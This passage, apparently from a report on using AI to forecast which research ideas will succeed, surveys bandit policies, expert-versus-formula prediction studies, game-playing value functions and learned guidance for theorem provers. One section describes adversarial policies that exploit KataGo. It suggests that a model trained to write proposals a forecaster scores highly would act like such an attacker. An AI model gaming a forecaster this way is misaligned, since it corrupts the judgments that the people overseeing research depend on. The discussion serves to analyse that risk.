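which gives about 0.91. The laboratory should therefore try the new process unless the established one works more than 91% of the time. With any number of options, the best policy is always to choose the one with the highest index. Weitzman's index is the special case in which a single test settles the matter.

Gittins's result requires strong assumptions. The chooser must know the odds, test one option at a time, and learn nothing about one option by testing another. An option must not change while it isn't being tested. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", though they show that the index often leads to good choices even when the assumptions fail.

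Other rules need less calculation. The upper-confidence-bound rule treats each option as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be. A standard version gives each option the score

success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of tests of all options and n the number of tests of this one. If one electrolyte recipe has succeeded in 30 of 50 tests and another in 2 of 5, their scores are about 1.00 and 1.67, so the laboratory tests the second recipe next. If that recipe kept succeeding 40% of the time, the rule would return to the first after about 18 more tests. In the long run the rule spends only a small and shrinking share of its tests on inferior recipes.

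Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead. For each recipe, the laboratory draws a random success rate from the range it considers plausible, with likelier rates drawn more often, and tests the recipe with the highest draw. With the same records and no earlier opinion about either recipe, it would choose the second about one time in five. As the evidence against a recipe grows, the laboratory tests it less often.

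Both rules also produce results for options that a laboratory following its best guess would have abandoned. But they require a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. A forecaster that only ranks ideas doesn't provide one, and an overconfident one will lead the laboratory to stop exploring too early.

### Scientific communities as bandit players

A scientific field also faces a bandit problem, because its members learn about a theory mainly when some of them work on it. In 1954, the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because he used a stain that doesn't show them well. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that the idea was right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

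The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to motivate a model of scientists as bandit players. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests the model. In the 2007 version, doctors know that an old treatment works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, and then updates that opinion using the results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

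Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better treatment. When every doctor sees every result, a run of unlucky results with the new treatment can lead them all to abandon it at once, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some doctors don't see those results and keep using the new treatment long enough to show that it works.

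The doctors in this model never try a treatment they think is worse just to learn about it, so they give no weight to the value of information. A single player following Gittins's policy would sometimes try such a treatment. In a community, though, each doctor would rather let somebody else try it.

Rosenstock and colleagues simulated many combinations of settings at least 10,000 times each and found that sparse networks had an advantage only on a small range of hard problems. With ten doctors, the difference in success rate between the sparsest and fullest networks was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The difference was larger when each doctor treated fewer patients per round and smaller in bigger groups. With 100 doctors and the original treatment success rate of 50.1%, the full network still reached the right answer 99.12%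 of the time, against 100% for the sparse one. The full network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the sparse one.

A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman includes scientists who sometimes try the option they think is worse. When these scientists do so often enough, full communication works better than restricted communication. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore prefer remedies that don't restrict communication, such as having more scientists who are stubborn or willing to explore, or requiring more data before a field settles a question. They consider a more general finding robust: a field does better if its members disagree for a while before they converge.

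A new research direction with a few small groups and noisy experiments is probably closer to the hard cases than a large medical specialty is, though it is hard to say which real fields resemble them. If so, an AI forecaster that most laboratories consulted could do some harm where its advice would be most welcome, because one mistaken forecast would discourage them all at once. Thompson sampling might reduce this problem, since laboratories that each drew their own random samples from the same forecast would often make different choices.

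### Where research departs from the models

Research ideas are usually related. If a coating fails because it cracks, the laboratory will expect less of similar coatings. Weitzman thought it plausible that a laboratory should favor projects whose results would reveal the most about others, but doubted that any simple rule could account for this in general. Later work has found rules for some cases. Zhang (2026), in *Nested Search*, arranges the options in a tree where related ones share a branch and the searcher learns about them gradually, and finds that an index still gives the best policy. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, reaches a similar result for a large class of learning rules. But research ideas are often related in ways that a single tree can't represent. A coating may share its chemistry with one project and its manufacturing method with another.

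People also often have no clear probabilities in mind when the choices are complex and unfamiliar. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) adapts Weitzman's problem to this case. A trained forecaster could supply the missing probabilities, but it would be least reliable for the ideas that least resemble its training examples. Those ideas may also have the best chance of a very high payoff, and Weitzman's index depends on that chance.

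Unlike a gambler, who can pull the same lever repeatedly, a laboratory usually cannot keep testing the same idea. Once it knows that a coating works, it has little reason to test it again. It could treat a whole class of ideas, such as electrolyte additives, as one option and each new additive as another pull. But researchers tend to try their best ideas first, so the tenth additive may be less promising than the first. Someone also has to decide which ideas belong to the same class, and a poor grouping would make the record of past successes misleading. The options can also change while the laboratory is not testing them, for example when a rival publishes the result.

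Finally, researchers invent many of their options. Fershtman and Pavan (2023), in *Searching for "Arms"*, study a decision-maker who can either explore the alternatives already on the list or search for new ones. Once the decision-maker starts searching, they return to the old alternatives only if searching becomes less productive. A laboratory with an AI system that writes proposals faces the same choice. To choose well, the laboratory needs to forecast the quality of both its current proposals and the next batch.

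## Statistical formulas against expert judgment

The forecasts a laboratory needs could come from its director's judgment or from a formula fitted to past projects. Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas, usually weighted sums, for more than 70 years, mostly on predictions about patients, students and offenders. Their results are an older precedent than Go for the idea that a machine can learn to forecast better than a trained professional.

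### What a fair contest requires

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which separated the information a forecaster uses from the way the forecaster combines it. In what Meehl called the clinical method, a person weighs the information in their head, which might include test scores or impressions from an interview. The statistical method uses a fixed rule that always turns the same inputs into the same forecast. A formula can use impressions too, if someone writes them down as numbers. For example, the battery director could record a feeling that a chemist is unusually careful as a rating from 1 to 5.

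Meehl was asking about how information is combined, so a fair comparison gives the formula and the experts the same information about the same cases. It must also test the formula on new cases, because a formula with enough adjustable weights can fit old ones by chance. Neither side should influence how outcomes are recorded. In one early comparison, on which psychiatric patients would benefit from shock therapy, the staff decided at a meeting afterward who had improved, which probably made their own predictions look better. The formula still did much better than the staff, even though its inputs were vague impressions of the kind the staff routinely formed.

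Meehl, a psychotherapist himself, wrote in 1956 that theory and reflection on his own work had led him to conclude that clinicians have certain unique abilities. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians in almost all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl's book reviewed, even though the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

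### Later comparisons

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Most of the studies came from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college performance, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts. Grove and colleagues excluded nonhuman outcomes such as the weather and horse races, and so would also have excluded battery life.

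Later reviews are more mixed. Across 56 years of research on mental health practitioners, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners' judgment in the most stringent sample of studies. In criminal justice, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues pointed out that two-thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. A preregistered meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then covered 31 direct comparisons with 45,673 judgments, and the tools again predicted violent offending better than unaided judgment.

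Doctors do much better against statistical rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) included only rules tested on different patients from those used to develop them. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rules and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, though in nine of these the rules raised fewer false alarms. The rules missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in the other two, where they also raised more false alarms. In 33 of the 46, the doctors had first collected patient information in a structured way, sometimes including the rule's own variables, which may have narrowed the gap between the doctors and the rules.

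*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 124 comparisons of how well prognostic models and clinicians distinguished patients who would do well from those who would do badly. Models did significantly better in 31 comparisons and clinicians in 35. The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration, meaning that events they gave a 20% chance happened closer to 20% of the time. But 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. A laboratory needs calibrated probabilities to use Weitzman's index, but not just to rank its ideas.

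### A model that outperforms the judge it copies

Most of these formulas were fitted to outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without being fitted to outcomes. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. In an early case of imitation learning, Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings.

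Of the 29 formulas, 25 matched the patients' diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on did. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas still did better than their psychologists.

A formula fitted to an expert's ratings can predict outcomes better than the expert does, because the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the battery director's ratings of projects combine a steady opinion, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the eventual cycle counts, and random variation from tiredness, mood or recent reading. If the random part makes up 36% of the variance in the ratings, their correlation with the cycle counts falls to 0.4. A formula fitted to enough ratings averages out the random part. If the steady opinion is roughly a weighted sum of recorded features of the projects, the formula's scores will have a correlation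 of 0.5 with the cycle counts.

Real experts also know things that a weighted sum leaves out, such as that two scores mean something different in combination. Goldberg's equation separates the two effects:

judge's correlation with the truth = formula's correlation × how closely the formula fits the judge + insight the formula misses

With his averages, this is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.046, or about 0.28. Inconsistency lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, and the insight missing from the formulas raised it by less than 0.05.

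The improvement in correlation, from 0.28 to 0.31, is small. For a laboratory picking the best of 100 ideas, it would raise the expected value of the pick by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed more of the noise and gave a correlation of 0.35. Goldberg also classed only three of the seven patient samples as uncontaminated, meaning that the diagnoses had not drawn on the same personality test. In the largest of these, with 181 patients, the psychologists did better than their formulas, with average correlations of 0.20 and 0.13 respectively.

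Kahneman and Klein nevertheless consider noise the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's main result, and they cite a large later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that found the effect to be widespread. But modeling a judge's decisions removes only random error. A model trained on journal editors' decisions could be more consistent than the editors and still share their prejudices.

### Why crude formulas do well

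*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that formulas with arbitrary weights usually predict at least as well as a copy of the expert. This suggests that the copy doesn't work because it captures the expert's way of weighing evidence. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put the variables on a common scale, made each one count in the sensible direction, and otherwise chose the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried equal weights. The table shows correlations with the true outcome.

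| Prediction | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
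| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, and this consistency gives even formulas with random weights an advantage over people. The exact weights matter less because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to agree. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. So the judges' knowledge of whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction was useful, but their judgment of how much each one matters added little or nothing.

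Equal weights even did better than fitted weights, except in Goldberg's data. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unreliable in small samples and need perhaps 15 or 20 cases per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The grades came from 90 students described by 10 variables, while Goldberg had 861 patients and 11 variables. A laboratory with 30 past projects should probably add up a few sensible ratings, but one with thousands can fit the weights to the results. In Goldberg's data, copying the psychologists raised the correlation by 0.03 and learning from the diagnoses raised it by 0.18, which suggests how much there is to gain from outcome labels.

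The Oregon comparison is weaker than it looks because the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Dawes also describes an apparent exception to Goldberg's finding, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of them 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, the models did better than most of the officers. Goldberg's finding therefore held, but the result can depend on how researchers prepare the variables.

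### What experts contribute

Someone also has to choose the variables. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded various features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did predict survival.

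Experts may also notice a rare fact that decides the outcome. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. If the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Data on past moviegoers would probably include too few broken legs for the formula to give them a weight. In the battery laboratory, a similar fact might be that the only supplier of the additive has closed.

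However, experts must be able to tell a broken leg from an ordinary exception. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better. People remember the cases where they would have beaten the formula and forget the others. The broken-leg objection is also weaker against a language model than against a formula with 11 inputs. A model given a full project description can account for the supplier's closure if the description mentions it and the model has enough background knowledge to infer its relevance.

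### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts with good intuitions, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that recognizable cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. An expert's confidence does not reliably indicate whether the conditions hold.

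Choosing experiments can come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since a researcher whose experiments finish within hours can see hundreds of results a year. Battery tests take longer, but the director can test many cells at once. Some choices still give poor feedback, and sample size is one of them. In the study that began Kahneman's work with Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, picked unsuitable sample sizes when they relied on intuition. A sample that is too small often produces an ambiguous result, which a researcher can easily blame on something else. Kahneman and Klein expect professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others in this way.

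Research programs are much less favorable for learning from feedback, because a director may see only six five-year programs end in a 30-year career. The feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he could spread the disease and make his own predictions come true. A director who gives favored programs the best staff and the most money may likewise mistake the effects of that support for good judgment.

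A model could get around the shortage of experience by learning from thousands of directors' programs, but more experience doesn't help if the environment has no regularities to learn. Kahneman and Klein think this is why the experts in Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasting did no better than untrained newspaper readers. If the success of research programs is equally unpredictable, a model will fail too. If there are weak cues, a model may do better than people, because statistical methods are good at finding such cues and using them consistently. Directors would perform poorly in either case, so their mistakes can't show which is true. A model that predicted which new programs would succeed better than chance would be evidence that the cues exist.

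### How far the precedent reaches

The studies since 1954 show that improving on experts' judgment is often easier than the experts believe and doesn't require a deep understanding of the subject. But these studies used fixed variables, many similar cases and recorded outcomes. Kahneman and Klein list the conditions for building such a formula: an adequate set of variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Choosing among electrolyte additives could meet all five conditions, while choosing a research program may meet only the one about benefit, because the benefit could be enormous.

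Unlike these formulas, the models now learning to forecast research read descriptions in ordinary language and have to determine what to look for, a task Dawes left to people. They are also not reliably consistent. Wen and colleagues found that language models often change their answer when two ideas swap places. A model that does this lacks the consistency that was the main reason even random weights outperformed human judges. Averaging its answers over several attempts and both orders should restore some of that consistency, much as averaging the judgments of the 29 psychologists did.

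## Learned value functions in games

People chose the variables for the formulas that outperformed experts. Game-playing programs have learned both which features to use and how much weight to give them. They do this by learning a value function, and some have learned it only from the results of their own games.

### How TD-Gammon learned from final results

A backgammon player gets feedback only when the game ends, and the result doesn't show which of the 50 or 60 moves deserve the credit. Looking ahead helps little, because the dice allow several hundred continuations at every turn. Strong players therefore depend on judging positions, and programmers had found it extremely hard to write that judgment down.

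Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that acquired it by playing against itself. The network reads a position and estimates the outcome. Simplified to a single estimate, White's chance of winning, the rule for adjusting the network after each move is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

Here w stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t. The learning rate α is a small constant that limits the size of each adjustment. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how changing each weight would change the estimate at move k. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each correction reaches earlier positions.

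If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, the rule shifts the weights so that the network would have rated the previous position higher. With λ at 0.7, the position before that gets 70% of the correction, and the one before that 49%. At the end of the game, the result z, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, replaces the next estimate. If the network gave White a 90% chance of winning in the last position and White lost, the difference is −0.9.

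Temporal-difference learning uses final results to correct the estimates for late positions, then uses those estimates to correct the ones for earlier positions. The battery laboratory could similarly use its estimate of a project after six months to correct the one it made after three. It would learn something before the project finished, but only if enough earlier projects had run to the end to make the six-month estimates reliable.

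TD-Gammon began by playing randomly, in games that could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, TD-Gammon far surpassed the earlier program. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

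TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out slotting and an alternative many times, and slotting did worse. A few top players then won tournaments with the alternative, and slotting virtually disappeared. A research forecaster that disagreed with nearly every expert would be much harder to check than TD-Gammon was.

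TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences between a master's move and a worse one. It still chose well because the moves available at any one turn lead to similar positions, and the network misjudged these by about the same amount, so the errors canceled out when it compared them. A research forecaster might likewise rank two versions of a coating correctly while misjudging both, but its errors are less likely to cancel when it compares a coating with a project in another field.

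### AlphaGo's memorized outcomes

Go was harder still. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for it, so programs had to learn from games instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. First, a policy network used imitation learning to predict the moves of strong amateurs. It then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against earlier versions of itself. Finally, a separate value network learned to predict the winner from a given position.

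The first value network memorized game results instead of learning to judge positions, a failure that matters for research data. DeepMind had trained it on complete games from an online Go server, labeling every position with the winner of its game. Successive positions differ by only one stone but share a label, so the network could recognize a game and recall who had won. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on the test data. DeepMind then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself. With this data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the network was memorizing very little.

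The human data contained almost as many positions, 29.4 million, but they came from 160,000 games and so had only 160,000 independent results. Similarly, if the battery laboratory writes 50 weekly reports on a project and labels each with the final cycle count, it has one independent result, not 50. Papers that come from the same project or use the same method can depend on one another in a similar way.

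The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the new games also came from a different player. Using separate games is also not the only remedy. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a newer network on games from the same server to predict both the next move and the winner, with much less weight on the winner. Its error in predicting the winner was 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing. Predicting moves requires features that are useful in many games, which leaves the network less capacity to memorize individual games. A research forecaster could similarly learn to predict both intermediate measurements and the final result.

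AlphaGo, which combined its networks with a search through possible continuations, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. For proposing moves in this search, a policy network trained to imitate people worked better than a stronger one trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves. But the stronger network's games were better for training the value network, which judges positions. This fits Oliver Sourbut's distinction between proposing ideas and judging them.

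### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, and AlphaZero extended its method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A single network reads the position and produces both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, the program runs many simulated continuations. At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo Zero follows the move with the highest

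Q + b × P × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the probability the network gives the move, and b sets how much the program explores. Like the upper-confidence-bound rule for bandit problems, this formula favors options with few tries, but the program spends few simulations on moves that the network rates as very unlikely. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses each move with a probability based on how many times it tried that move.

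When the game ends, the program adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define it for each position as

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. In the second, π(a) is the probability the search assigned to move a, p(a) is the probability the network assigned to it before the search, and the sum covers all moves. This term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the third, θ is the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent memorization.

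The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so learning to match the search improves the network. The improved network makes the next search better, and the game results keep the process directed at winning. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

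To find out what human games contribute, Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network, trained by self-play, with one of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional players' moves (54.3% correct against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero's was better at predicting the winners of professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. Calling every position even would give an error of 0.25. (A sentence in the paper's main text gives the opposite result for winners, but its table of errors clearly shows this one.) AlphaGo Zero was also the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

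Comparing how well the networks predicted winners is somewhat unfair, because the human-trained network's training gave so little weight to that task. Even so, the network that agreed less often with experts' choices was better at predicting who won their games. Agreement with experts may therefore be a poor test of research taste once a model approaches or passes their level.

### Learning without the rules

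AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move. Researchers considering a new coating have no such rules for how it will behave. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presents MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list and a possible move to produce a list for the next position, along with any immediate reward. A third part turns each list into move probabilities and a value estimate.

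The search can then look ahead through imagined moves. MuZero is trained to predict, for up to five moves ahead, the moves the search recommended, the rewards that followed and the eventual outcome. Its internal numbers only have to support these predictions and don't have to describe the board. A model of research might similarly be useful for planning without simulating every atom in a battery.

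MuZero matched AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, though looking ahead helped much less there than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero still had to play the real games to learn. A version designed to need less experience used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A system can learn without being given the rules if it can play often enough, but few laboratories can repeat their experiments that many times.

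### Judgment without search

Researchers often have to judge an idea without being able to work through its consequences. These networks have a similar limitation when they play without search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

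*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to play chess without search. The chess engine Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15 billion labels for training. The largest model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, very few of which began from positions in its training data.

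The labels came from Stockfish's search rather than from game results, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based program into a network. Stockfish also evaluated each position separately, which avoids the shared labels that caused AlphaGo's memorization. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same setup but trained on the labels differently, and its network nearly matched the puzzle performance of AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move. But research has no equivalent of Stockfish that can accurately score billions of unfinished projects.

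Self-play can produce similar strength without labels from another engine. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and it also learned from games in which the program searched before each move.

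Search still adds a lot to a trained network. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, search raised AlphaZero's rating from 1992 with the value network alone to 2470, and Leela's from 2418 to 2858. With gaps this large, the version with search should score more than 90% against the version without it. The strongest chess engine still relied on search, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). A research forecaster could gain from search in the same way only if it could predict the results of several successive experiments fairly accurately.

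### Positions that beat superhuman programs

A value function can be very accurate on the positions that usually arise and badly wrong on others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo's network, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

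The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting the whole ring be captured. The attacker loses to amateurs, but the same trick works against other superhuman programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

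KataGo had learned through self-play, which can leave such weaknesses in place even though each player benefits from finding the other's mistakes. If neither player often steers the game toward a certain kind of position, neither learns to judge it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same attack.

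A laboratory that uses a forecaster to rank its own researchers' proposals is in less danger than KataGo was, because nature is not an adversary searching for ideas that the forecaster will overrate. A model trained to write proposals that the forecaster scores highly is much more like KataGo's attacker. The Go results suggest that fixing the errors such a model has already found would not be enough to protect the forecaster.

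### Which features of Go research shares

In 1995, Tesauro warned that applications outside games might lack two advantages of games, the ability to simulate the whole environment and the ability to generate unlimited experience. A financial trader, for example, may have only a fixed amount of historical data. Research fields differ in how many of these advantages they offer.

| Feature of Go | Formal mathematics | Small AI experiments | Battery testing | Choosing research programs |
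|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes, within a task | Yes, but partly unknown | No |
| Perfect simulator | Yes | Yes, for the small model itself | No | No |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Undisputed winner | Yes, for a given theorem | Yes, if the score is the goal | Yes, if cycle count is the goal | No |
| Opponent that supplies a curriculum | Partly | Partly | No | No |

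Formal mathematics is the closest match to games because a computer can check every step, and researchers have also trained value functions on unfinished proofs. In small AI experiments, running the code gives the true result for the model being tested, but that result is only an imperfect guide to what will work in a much larger model. MuZero learned to play well without being given the rules, which suggests that partly unknown rules are less of an obstacle than changing ones. Unlike a winning position in Go, a promising research direction may lose its value when someone else solves the problem.

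The fields differ most in how quickly they can repeat experiments. AlphaGo Zero's first training run used 4.9 million games. If an AI experiment takes five minutes on one chip, a company with 1,000 chips could run that many experiments in 17 days. A battery laboratory that completes 200 tests a year would need 24,500 years. Research forecasters may need far fewer examples, because a language model starts with broad general knowledge and AlphaGo Zero started with none. But research projects vary much more than games of Go, which all have the same board and goal.

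Success in Go means winning, but research has an undisputed best result only after someone chooses a standard for judging it. A proof, for example, establishes that a theorem is true but not whether it was worth proving.

The opponent is perhaps the hardest feature to reproduce. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay evenly matched and their results remain informative. Wang and colleagues had to create a similar progression for their attacker, which at first would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo. They trained it against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

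AI developers could do something similar with Ryan Greenblatt's bug-finding exercises by having one model plant bugs in training recipes and another look for them, with both improving together. In mathematics, a program could generate easier versions of a theorem it can't yet prove. A battery laboratory can also start with easier problems, but it would have to choose them itself, and solving them might teach it little about the hard ones.

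## Learned search guidance in theorem proving and mathematics

In formal mathematics, as in Go, a program can learn from earlier attempts which steps are worth trying.

### Proofs as trees of goals

Suppose a program has to prove that for every whole number n there is a larger prime. It could start by letting p be the smallest factor greater than 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It then has two smaller goals left, to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n. A different first step would leave different goals, so the possibilities form a tree in which each goal branches into the steps that might help prove it, and each step branches into the goals it leaves. The program has a proof once its chosen steps leave no goals.

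If ten steps look plausible at every goal, there are a trillion possible sequences of 12 steps. A model that can narrow the ten to two reduces that number to 4,096.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A finished proof therefore gets an exact outcome label, usually within seconds. Failures are less informative, because when a proof search runs out of time, the goal may be false or just hard to prove. The label also applies only to the formal statement. If someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

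### Learning which step to try

Many automated provers assume the theorem is false and look for a contradiction. They write this assumption and the axioms as short logical statements called clauses, then combine clauses until two conflict. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) describes the main loop, in which the prover repeatedly picks the unprocessed clause with the best score and combines it with those it has already processed. A search can generate millions of clauses, so the scoring rule largely determines whether it succeeds.

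*ENIGMA* (2017) supplemented the usual hand-written rules with a classifier trained on earlier successful searches. Clauses that contributed to a proof served as positive examples, and the other clauses the prover had selected served as negative ones. The first version used a linear classifier, a weighted sum like the formulas that outperformed clinicians. Later versions used decision trees and neural networks, according to *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021). A model that picks better clauses but takes ten times as long may prove fewer theorems. In 2019, Jan Jakubův and Josef Urban reported that learned guidance improved the performance of one strategy of the prover E by 70% on the Mizar library of formal mathematics, with the same time limit.

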